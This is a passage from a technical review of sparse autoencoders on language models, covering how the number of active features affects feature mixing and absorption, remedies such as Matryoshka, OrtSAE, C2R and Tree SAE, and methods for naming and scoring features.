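- At 5, every feature was affected, and those for common concepts suffered most.

They then built the correct dictionary by hand and allowed it only 5 active features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, which had mixed features.

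This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing autoencoders. Papers that propose a new design generally plot reconstruction error against the number of active features and favor the design with the lowest curve. In this toy model, the correct dictionary has higher error than its competitors at every *k* below 11, so researchers using this test there would reject a training method that learned it perfectly. Much of the case for top-K over L1, and for BatchTopK over top-K, rests on such plots, which are good evidence about error but weak evidence about the quality of the features.

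Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar result in *SynthSAEBench*, using larger artificial data with 16,384 known concepts that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. They trained five designs. Matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, had the lowest reconstruction error, but its features matched the known concepts poorly. The design whose features matched best reconstructed the data poorly.

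### Why reconstruction error favors mixing

The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* starts with an autoencoder that has two features and k = 1, so only one feature can be active on each token. Concept 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with concept 2 on another 40%. Neither occurs on the remaining 20%. Both concepts have strength 1. If the first feature points exactly at concept 1, the error is 0 when concept 1 is alone and 1 when both are present, because concept 2 is lost. The average error across all tokens is therefore 0.4.

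Now let the first feature lean toward concept 2, so that its direction is proportional to α times concept 1 plus (1 − α) times concept 2. The average error becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \frac{0.4(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

At α = 0.6, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 on tokens with concept 1 alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 on tokens with both. The average error drops to 0.154, well under half that of the correct feature.

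Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second feature pointed at concept 2 throughout. If that feature could also move, the error could fall to zero. The first feature would track concept 1, the second would point at the sum of both concepts, and each token would need only one active feature. The second feature would then combine concepts, much as the MNIST features at *k* = 10 combined more than one part of a digit.

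The general result covers any number of concepts. Suppose feature *i* wins a place on some tokens where concept *j* is present but gets no place, and call this situation *A*. Turning feature *i* slightly toward concept *j*, by an amount ε, recovers some of what was lost. With *m* for the concepts' strengths, the loss changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

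The rate is negative, so a small enough turn always lowers the overall loss. The turn raises the loss on tokens where concept *j* is absent or already has its own place among the *k*, but only in proportion to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum if some tokens have more than *k* active concepts.

This proof assumes an autoencoder without biases, and it predicts positive mixing whether or not the concepts are correlated. The experiments gave negative mixing for negative correlations and none for unrelated concepts. The constant *b* in the decoder probably explains the difference. In the extreme case where concept *j* never gets a place, *b* can supply its average amount, and feature *i* only has to predict how far *j* departs from that average. With *z* for the concepts' strengths on each token, including zeros, the best turn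 is then the slope of an ordinary regression:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)}$$

This has the same sign as the correlation and is zero for unrelated concepts.

A concept can also be left out because the dictionary has no feature for it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that autoencoders with fewer features than there are concepts mix correlated concepts, and that the mixing gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. They consider it almost certain that autoencoders trained on language models have too few features. If so, choosing the right *k* reduces mixing but cannot eliminate it.

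A narrower dictionary also calls for a smaller *k*, because fewer concepts have a feature that could be active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the 50-concept model only 25 features, the features were cleanest near *k* = 7.6, though still somewhat mixed. That value is the average number of the 25 most common concepts that were active at once. In the SynthSAEBench tests, with 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts and a true L0 of 34, a setting of about 25 worked well for most designs. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised *k* from 15 to 45, features missed fewer tokens where their concept was present but fired on more tokens where it was absent.

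### Too low, too high and the order of training

When *k* is low, almost any concept can be left out of the top *k* on a token where another concept is included. Training therefore pushes nearly every feature to mix concepts, which is why none survived intact at *k* = 5. When *k* is above the true L0, a correct dictionary can represent every concept present, so this pressure disappears. The extra active features still let the autoencoder spread one concept over several features, but it does not have to give up the correct features.

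Setting *k* too high is safer than setting it too low, but only up to a point, and the number of features that remain correct seems to depend on the size of the excess. The value of 18 was only 1.6 times the true L0. In Bal's toy network, each feature was active 5% of the time, so about 1.1 of the 22 well-represented features were active at once. The share of those 22 that the dictionary matched fell from 100% at *k* = 4 to 53% at *k* = 6, 23% at *k* = 9 and 11% at *k* = 13. The last two values of *k* also exceed the 8 dimensions of the network's hidden state, so many wrong combinations of features can reconstruct it.

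Whether *k* rises or falls during training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two autoencoders on the 50-concept model, both finishing at the correct *k* of 11. The one that started at 20 learned the correct features. The one that started at 2 still had many wrong features after 5,000 steps at the correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it was stuck in a local minimum, because mixed features were the best solution available when *k* was low. Makhzani and Frey's schedule also lowers *k* during training, though they adopted it to prevent dead features.

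### Decoder similarity

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so a method for finding *k* has to work without it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the fact that features which have absorbed parts of the same concept point in more similar directions. If two features are otherwise at right angles and have absorbed amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a shared concept, the cosine of the angle between them is γᵢγⱼ. Their measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the *n* features in the dictionary:

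$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(D_i, D_j)\right|$$

In the 50-concept model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the 50 concepts were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which made the concepts themselves overlap.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features, the same number as in CoCoMix, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For comparison, they ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a handful of features predict a known property of the text. On both models, the average similarity jumped once *k* fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same value. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and its minimum fell somewhere in that range. The bend just before the jump was therefore a better guide for choosing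 *k* than the minimum.

At layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK had its minimum near 200 and JumpReLU between 250 and 300. With *k* at 750, some BatchTopK features seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one value of *k* can be too high for some features and too low for others. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed on Neuronpedia had fewer than 100 active features per token, which their results suggest is too few.

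The figure of 200 depends on two indirect measures agreeing at a few layers of two models. The average similarity can also hide features that are nearly the same. In the Pythia 70M experiment, most features of the top-K autoencoder overlapped little, but *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* found some that were almost identical. Similarity values are comparable only between autoencoders trained on the same hidden states, because random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 0.029 in GPT-2's 768. A sweep over *k* is therefore unavoidable.

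A deeper limit of the toy models is that they assume concepts are separate directions that add up, while some concepts in language models appear to lie on circles. A real hidden state may not even have a true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the token "Canada" might activate concepts for countries, North America, nouns and words that start with C. Whether "country in North America" counts as one concept or two depends on how finely one divides concepts, and the right *k* would change accordingly.

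I would still trust the warning against a low *k* more than any particular value.

The warning follows from the loss function whenever a token has more active concepts than the autoencoder has places for, but the value of 200 comes from a few sweeps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain top-K autoencoders on language models, but they expect the same result because BatchTopK is so similar.

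### Designs that set k themselves

Several designs try to avoid a single fixed *k*. AdaptiveK sets *k* from the predicted complexity of the text. GPT-4.1-mini rates passages for complexity on a scale from 0 to 10, and a linear function of the hidden state is fitted to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.72 on Pythia 70M. In one example, the number of active features rose from 103 for the simplest texts to 394 for the most complex. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at the same sparsity.

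That result is open to the objection in *Sparse but Wrong*, since the lower error may come from more mixing. A passage's complexity is also only a rough guide to the number of concepts on one token. Yao and colleagues trained mainly on the last token of each passage, whereas CoCoMix needs targets at every position.

Another design, AFA, adds features until the length of the code is close to the length of the hidden state. This tends to produce a very large k. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), the Top-AFA version settled at about 1,184 active features, while most of the other designs were set to about 380. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, against 97.0% for top-K, but used three times as many features.

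JumpReLU may be the most promising option. In the 50-concept model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it had almost the same number of active features across a wide range of penalties, close to the true 11. On Gemma, it also lost less probing performance than BatchTopK when many features were active, perhaps because each feature has its own threshold. They also tried adjusting *k* automatically during training to minimise decoder similarity, which worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

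### A procedure for choosing k

These results suggest the following procedure for a top-K or BatchTopK autoencoder.

1. Decide what the features are for and how to measure success. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026), a smaller *k* gave more accurate estimates of an effect, while a larger *k* gave better coverage, so the best value depended on which mattered more.
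2. Fix the layer and the size of the dictionary first, because the best *k* depends on both.
3. Train autoencoders over a wide range of *k*, for example 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Start each one above its final value and bring it down.
4. Plot decoder similarity against *k* and rule out the values below the bend, where similarity rises sharply.
5. Compare the remaining values on the task itself. For training targets, that means training a small student on each set of targets.
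6. If several values do equally well, prefer one slightly above the bend to one slightly below it.

Reconstruction error and ease of naming are both poor guides for choosing *k*. O'Neill and colleagues found that names predicted features better when *k* and the dictionary were smaller, probably because the features were coarser.

### Was 32 a safe choice for CoCoMix?

Tack and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with *k* = 32 and do not report trying other values. The discussion below is inference, because none of the sweeps described here included GPT-2.

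The value of *k* was probably too low. Autoencoders with the same number of features needed about 200 active ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-2's hidden states are about a third as large and may hold fewer concepts at once. If the right *k* were proportional to the number of dimensions, it would be around 70 for GPT-2, but nobody has shown that *k* scales this way.

Using pre-activations in the attribution score can recover concepts that top-K selection dropped, but it cannot separate concepts that training has already mixed into one direction. Suppose a feature's direction is its own concept plus 0.2 times another, and on some token the teacher's loss has a gradient of 0 for the first concept and 5 for the second. The feature's gradient is then 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. If its pre-activation is large enough, the feature becomes a target because of the second concept, which its name doesn't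 mention.

A blend of concepts that often occur together may still be a useful target. The student only needs a target that it can predict and that is relevant to the next token, and a blend can be both. The gains that Tack and colleagues report show that targets from a *k* of 32 can help, but another value might help more. Targets from autoencoders with *k* at 32, 64 and 128 could be compared in the setup they used for most of their smaller experiments, a 69-million-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens of text.

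Mixing would do more harm if someone selected targets by name. Tack and colleagues suggest that future work might make a model safer by removing unsafe concepts from the targets. If several features each contain part of an unsafe concept, deleting only the one named after it would leave the other parts in the training signal and remove any harmless concepts that feature also contains.

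## Keeping features distinct from one another

Top-K selection only limits how many features are active on each token. It does not compare features with one another or check that a feature responds to the same concept from one token to the next, so it does not ensure that concepts stay distinct, though people sometimes credit it with doing so. Within that limit, training mainly reduces the reconstruction error, and features that overlap or represent two concepts at once can do that very well.

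### Absorption

Suppose the hidden state for the word "short" is the sum of two vectors, (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word's own meaning. The hidden state is then (1, 1), while other words that start with S have (1, 0) in these two dimensions. A dictionary with one feature per concept needs both features to reconstruct the hidden state for "short". If the second feature points along (1, 1) instead, it can reconstruct that hidden state by itself.

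Both reconstructions are exact, but the merged feature takes one of the *k* places instead of two, which leaves a place for a feature that represents something else in the hidden state. With *k* = 1, the merged feature has an error of 0, and the correct dictionary has an error of 1, which is half the hidden state's squared length.

The place is saved only if the "starts with S" feature stays off on "short". Scoring weights of (1, −1) do this by giving 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). The feature still fires on the other S words and its decoder direction is still (1, 0), so anyone looking at its strongest examples would name it "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this defect absorption, where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role.

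Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. They then made the second concept occur only alongside the first, with the first present in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became a combination of both concepts' directions. This autoencoder used an L1 penalty, but they also found absorption in top-K autoencoders trained on Llama 3.2 1B.

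The "short" example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. At layer 3 of the 2B model, feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the hidden states to find the true "starts with S" direction. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to identify the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the S component from its direction, switching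 it off had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure counts a case only if the main features for a letter are completely off and a single other feature has clearly taken over, so they think it underestimates the true rate. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell as more features were active. Raising *k* therefore reduces absorption, but the first-letter features also fired on more of the wrong words when more features were active.

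Absorption would leave some positives out of the training targets. "Starts with S" would be a target on "sand" and "sister" but not on "short", so the student would have to learn the autoencoder's exceptions along with the concept. CoCoMix's use of pre-activations in the attribution score doesn't solve this, because in the example the pre-activation of "starts with S" on "short" is 0, which makes the score 0 whatever the gradient is. A missing first-letter target probably matters little for predicting the next token, but a missing "negation" or "past tense" target could matter more.

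### The lemma behind the example

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, put the argument in general form. They take two concepts at right angles. Some tokens contain only the first, and others contain both, with strengths *z*₁ and *z*₂. Let α be the share of the first concept that the second feature takes over on the tokens with both. The two activations there are

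$$c_1 = (1-\alpha)\,z_1, \qquad c_2 = \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

According to the lemma, when reconstruction quality is equal, both the L1 penalty and top-K favor complete absorption (α = 1) over the correct dictionary (α = 0). The L1 penalty favors absorption because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. On "short", the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1.41. Top-K favors absorption because the number of active features falls from two to one.

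Each small step toward absorption lowers the L1 penalty, while top-K saves a place only when absorption is complete. At α = 0.5, for example, the activations on "short" are 0.5 and 1.12. Their sum has fallen to 1.62, but they continue to take up two places. Training with top-K can still reach complete absorption through the same gradual mixing that a low *k* causes.

The lemma assumes that the second concept never occurs without the first, which is true of "starts with S" and "short" but not of most pairs of concepts. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which a single merged direction can achieve only if the strengths of the two concepts keep the same ratio on every token. If "short" sometimes has the hidden state (2, 1), a feature along (1, 1) can get no closer than (1.5, 1.5), an error of 0.5. This is better than dropping the weaker concept, which gives an error of 1, but worse than using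 both correct features.

Top-K limits the number of features active on each token, regardless of the reconstruction error. If a token needs fewer than K features, the correct dictionary reconstructs it as well as one with merged features, so training doesn't favor merging. In practice, another feature would nearly always improve the reconstruction, because so much of the hidden state is still missing from it.

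### Splitting and composite features

Splitting spreads one concept over several narrower features. A dictionary might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for uppercase L and another for lowercase L. They do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both features are easy to find and neither has hidden exceptions.

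Clean splits would do little harm as training targets either. The student would have to predict "uppercase L" or "lowercase L" instead of "L", with fewer examples of each. Near-duplicates are worse because they point in almost the same direction. If small differences decide which one fires, the student can identify the right concept and still predict the wrong index. They could also take two of CoCoMix's four targets on a token, since the teacher's loss has almost the same gradient along both directions.

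A composite feature stands for a combination of concepts, such as "red triangle". The arithmetic is the same as for "short", except that neither concept implies the other. Suppose a text describes objects in ten colours and ten shapes. Separate features would take up 20 dictionary entries and two places per object, while composite features would take up 100 entries but only one place per object. Because top-K limits the number of places, composite features become attractive when the dictionary is large.

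Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A feature like this combines several concepts into one target. A student that learns to predict "red triangle" is not rewarded for recognising red in a red square, and "red" may never appear as a target on its own.

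### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to protect general features by making part of the dictionary work alone. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as several autoencoders of increasing size, each contained in the next. The smallest uses only the first *m*₁ features, the next uses the first *m*₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the form that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives, with a loss that adds up the errors of all the sizes *M*,

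$$\hat{h}^{(m)} = D_{1:m}\,c_{1:m} + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert h - \hat{h}^{(m)} \rVert^2$$

Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in the full one. If the general feature fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) and has an error of 1. If it stays off, the error is 2. Absorption now increases the error, because the smallest dictionary lacks the specific feature that would otherwise represent "starts with S" as well.

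This protection works only between groups. If both features are in the same group, no reconstruction uses one without the other, so training encourages merging them as much as before. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that features within a group can still be redundant or composite, and that the extra reconstructions add computation to training. The first group is also a very narrow dictionary, so it should be especially prone to the mixing that comes from having too few features.

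Another weakness is that a second training run may not find the same features. Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a stable core of features by repeatedly training autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. After each run they scored the features in the smallest reconstruction by their effect on the next-token loss, much as CoCoMix scores its targets, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total. They copied only those features' scoring weights into the next autoencoder, froze them and trained everything else from scratch.

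After seven runs, 197 features had survived the last two selections. In tests with other values of *k*, few features carried over from run to run at 20 to 80, but many did at 160 and 320. With a core of features like this, a target index could keep roughly the same meaning after the autoencoder is retrained. However, only the scoring weights stay fixed, so a feature's threshold and decoder direction can still change.

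### Penalties on similar directions

OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a penalty when a feature's direction is too similar to that of its nearest neighbour. In the example, the merged feature along (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "starts with S". The penalty pushes the merged feature back toward (0, 1), where it can no longer rebuild "short" by itself.

Jin and colleagues designed C2R to penalise the pattern of activations as well. Their penalty works in four steps.

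1. For each feature *i*, find the feature *j* with the most similar decoder direction.
2. Square the cosine similarity ρ between them, counting negative values as zero.
3. List each feature's activations across all the tokens in the batch, as *Z*ᵢ and *Z*ⱼ, and add the lengths of the two lists.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, average over all *n* features, and add a multiple of this to the training loss.

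$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\bigl(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert\bigr)$$

In a batch with "short" and three other S words, the correct dictionary gives "starts with S" activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and "short" activations of (0, 0, 0, 1). Their lengths, 2 and 1, add up to 3. With absorption, the activations become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1.41), and the lengths add up to 3.15. An L1 penalty is instead lower with absorption, because the sum of activations falls from 5 to 4.41. Penalizing length across the batch therefore gives a lower penalty when one feature covers a concept everywhere than when two features share it.

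The sum of lengths would not remove absorption completely. With *A* for the first concept's summed squared strength on tokens where it is alone, and *B* for the second concept's on tokens with both, the sum is lowest at

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

In this batch *A* is 3 and *B* is 1, so the second feature would still absorb 37% of the first concept. Jin and colleagues measured a median *A*/*B* of about 82 in trained autoencoders, which lowers the figure to 10%. In 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked, α was above this point, so the penalty pushes α down. The similarity weight can remove the rest, because it is zero when the two directions are at right angles.

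The comparison of designs used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and *k* = 100. The measures come from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. In the table, the top-K rows are single runs and the others are averages of five. The label "C2R" by itself means C2R added to BatchTopK. The last column compares the model's output distribution with its normal one, where 1 means no change and 0 means as much damage as setting the hidden state to zero.

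| Design | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Similarity to nearest feature | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 26.8% | 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
| Top-K with C2R | 7.5% | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

Plain top-K had the most absorption, which seems to conflict with the claim that it keeps concepts distinct. All the remedies reduced absorption a great deal, and Matryoshka reduced it most. Jin and colleagues object that Matryoshka sacrifices reconstruction quality, but the loss here is only about 0.002, and at layer 20 of the same model it preserved the output slightly better than BatchTopK.

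C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because their confidence intervals for absorption overlap. The gap was wider on Llama 3 8B, where C2R had a rate of 4.1% and OrtSAE 9.8%, with Matryoshka again lowest at 3.5%. Absorption also varied greatly by model, with BatchTopK at 14.7% on Llama 3 8B but 0.7% on Qwen3-8B.

The evidence on splitting is limited. The test covers only the 26 first letters, so the top-K score of 1.35 means nine extra features in total, and on Qwen3-8B all four designs tested had the same score. The test also measures spelling, so it may be of little use for predicting how "mathematics" splits into "algebra" and "geometry".

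OrtSAE and C2R directly train for low similarity, so their scores of 0.10 are not independent evidence of better features. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.09, so the penalties have removed almost all the similarity between neighbours, including any that reflected a real relationship, such as that between Monday and Tuesday. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress legitimate overlap.

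OrtSAE adds less than 10% to training time, and C2R adds slightly more than OrtSAE does. Both limit the extra time by comparing features only within random blocks of 8,192, and only every fifth step. OrtSAE left 4.6% of features dead and C2R 0.9%, compared with about 0.1% for the others. The penalty strength also needs tuning. Doubling it from the chosen value in C2R reduced absorption further but lowered the output score from 0.963 to 0.952.

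SAEBench also tests whether switching off a few features removes a misleading association from a classifier. Matryoshka scored 0.117, C2R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086, top-K 0.048 and BatchTopK 0.035. The test matters for the idea of making a model safer by removing unsafe targets.

### Explicit parents and children

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. They divide the features into levels and give each feature at most one parent, from a lower level. A feature with a parent can fire only if the parent also fires. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", merging their directions no longer reduces the number of active features, because both must be active anyway. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, so the parents are also trained to reconstruct as much as they can without their children.

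The autoencoder learns which concepts belong under which without a predefined hierarchy. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure moves dead features to new parents, favoring parents that have accumulated a large reconstruction error relative to their number of children. Halfway through training, it removes the parent requirement for features that are still dead.

Two features can fire together without representing a parent concept and its child. In one autoencoder, Cao and colleagues found a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was always active, though only weakly, when another feature responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". They therefore also require both features' directions to point toward the child concept, which they locate with a probe. By this stricter test, Tree SAE found many more genuine parent-child pairs than top-K or Matryoshka autoencoders, though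 some of its assigned pairs still fail.

These results are especially relevant to CoCoMix because Cao and colleagues used the same teacher, GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features, of which between 32 and 80 were active. Tree SAE and Matryoshka both had less absorption and splitting than top-K at every setting, and Tree SAE reconstructed the hidden states better than Matryoshka or top-K. Lower error again came with worse features in matching pursuit, the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than top-K.

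The main drawback is more dead features, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree. If used as targets, parent and child features would often appear together, so a student would be trained on both the general concept and the specific one. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that few of them are duplicates.

### Changing the selection rule

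An ordinary autoencoder covers a concept that lies on a circle, such as the days of the week, with many narrow features. A block-sparse autoencoder uses small groups of directions, called blocks, and top-K selects whole blocks by the length of their activations. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) compares the two approaches on artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved concepts. Blocks recovered the concepts much better than single directions did, but some concepts still split between two blocks.

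Their remedy, tournament top-K, takes the overlap between blocks into account when selecting them. For each input, it goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless its overlap with an already accepted block is above 0.1. In that case, it skips the weaker block and records a win for the stronger. It stops once it has accepted *k* blocks. If the overlap between two blocks ever rises above 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever both are up for selection.

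The contests prevent two blocks that share a concept from dividing it between them on the same input. Each has to learn to reconstruct the whole concept, which makes them more alike until one permanently loses. The share of well-recovered concepts rose from 77% to 90% on the harder version of the data, in which some concepts tended to occur together. The contests start only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks overlap early in training before settling on different concepts.

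Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the tournament only on artificial data, and its thresholds may not suit real hidden states. The tournament also wouldn't fix absorption in an ordinary autoencoder. If "short" already points along (1, 1), the rule would skip "starts with S" whenever "short" had been selected, producing the same gap that absorption creates.

### Filtering after training

A filter can remove duplicate features without retraining the autoencoder. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set of features that can stand in for an existing classifier. It adds features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the current set gets wrong. For text, it drops any candidate whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that of a feature already chosen.

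On a news classification task, about 94 features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier on the full dictionary, where 31,477 features were active. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 features reached 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for the full dictionary. Stammer and colleagues did not compare selection with and without the similarity filter, so its contribution is unknown. They switched the filter off for images.

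CoCoMix could apply the same check when choosing its targets. After taking the feature with the highest attribution score, it would skip any later candidate too similar to one already chosen, so all four targets would represent different concepts. This would add only a few comparisons per token.

The threshold would have to be chosen carefully, however. If "starts with S" were already a target, the filter would drop the merged "short" feature, which has a similarity of 0.71, and the word's own meaning would be lost with it. The filter may also miss real absorption, since feature 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction. It cannot restore a target that absorption has removed, so it would work best on features from an autoencoder that already has little absorption, such as a Matryoshka autoencoder.

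## Testing whether a feature matches its name

A feature can be distinct from all its neighbours and still have the wrong name. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. One feature was named "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another, which Neuronpedia described as instructions for web development, responded to the programming language Dart. In both cases, new texts written to fit the original name did not activate the feature.

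### From activating texts to a name

The usual procedure resembles the one that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built for very large dictionaries in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

1. Run a large body of text through the model, 10 million tokens in their case, and record where each feature activates.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the feature is active, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description. This becomes the name.
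3. Give the name and some other passages to a language model, and ask which of the passages activate the feature.

Step 3 is called detection scoring. A variant called fuzzing marks certain tokens in each passage and tests whether they are the right ones. Paulo and colleagues estimate that naming a million features costs $200, so naming all 32,768 features in the CoCoMix autoencoder would cost about $7.

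Suppose a feature responds to any change in a price or a rate, but most strongly to news of rising interest rates. A language model that sees only the strongest passages names it "rising interest rates". The test uses 50 new passages from the feature's whole range of activation and 50 on which it is inactive. The scoring model picks out 20 of the active passages and 1 of the inactive ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{20}{20+1} = 95\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{20}{50} = 40\%$$

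Precision is the share of passages chosen by the scoring model that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that the model chooses. This name has high precision but doesn't cover most of the passages that activate the feature. If all 50 active passages had come from the feature's strongest activations, the scoring model might have chosen 48 of them, giving a recall of 96% for the same feature and name.

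The 95% precision overstates how well the name would work on ordinary text, because half the test passages activate the feature and very little ordinary text does. Suppose the feature is active in 1% of passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the name would correctly identify 40 of the 100 active ones and, at the same error rate of 1 in 50, wrongly identify 198 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Its precision would then be 40/238, or 17%.

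Paulo and colleagues found that names based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be concise but too narrow, while names based on passages spread evenly over the activation range can be too vague. Randomly chosen inactive passages are mostly about unrelated subjects, so even a vague name can exclude them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction fires. For the example feature, these might be passages about interest rates that stayed the same. The paper also takes the naming and test passages from separate articles, and has two language models test each other's names.

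*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a feature fires when its concept is present. A language model reads 15 passages that activate the feature and writes ten similar ones, and the score is the share of new passages that also activate it. Some features that were easy to interpret scored low. Absorption would have this effect, since a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" can still have a clear name. In early trials, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the language model also saw the feature's name, which suggests that the names left out or distorted something in the examples.

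### Scores that change with the sample

A name's score also depends on which passages are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment while varying the text collection, the random draw of passages, the naming model and the wording of the name. One scoring method they used was simulation scoring, an older method in which a language model predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. With this method, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores on Pythia-160M, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

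Average scores can be stable even when the ranking of individual features is not. On the same model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text (chance is 0.5). But on three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as often as chance would predict. Anyone selecting well-named features by score should therefore score them on several samples. Small differences in naming scores between autoencoder designs also mean little unless the studies used the same procedure. Detection was the steadiest method, while fuzzing scores changed even when the name was only reworded.

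A low score can result from a bad name or from a problem with the feature itself. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people tell which. Three language models name each feature, three methods score each name, and a person sorts a sample of features into five categories. A classifier then sorts the rest. The categories are well-explained features, features whose names miss a pattern in spelling, features whose names miss a pattern in context, features with no coherent pattern, and pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, one such pair consists of two features that both respond to tokens starting with "sta". Better names can fix the missed patterns, but not the incoherent features or the arbitrary pairs. The tool uses agreement among the three models as a sign of reliability, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that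 the models may share biases.

### Probing with annotated texts

Sparse probing starts from a concept rather than a generated name. Researchers take texts that people have labeled, for example by sentiment or programming language, and find the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a simple classifier on that feature alone or on a handful of features. High accuracy shows that the feature tracks the concept in those texts, but not that the model uses the feature. The method covers only concepts for which labeled data exists.

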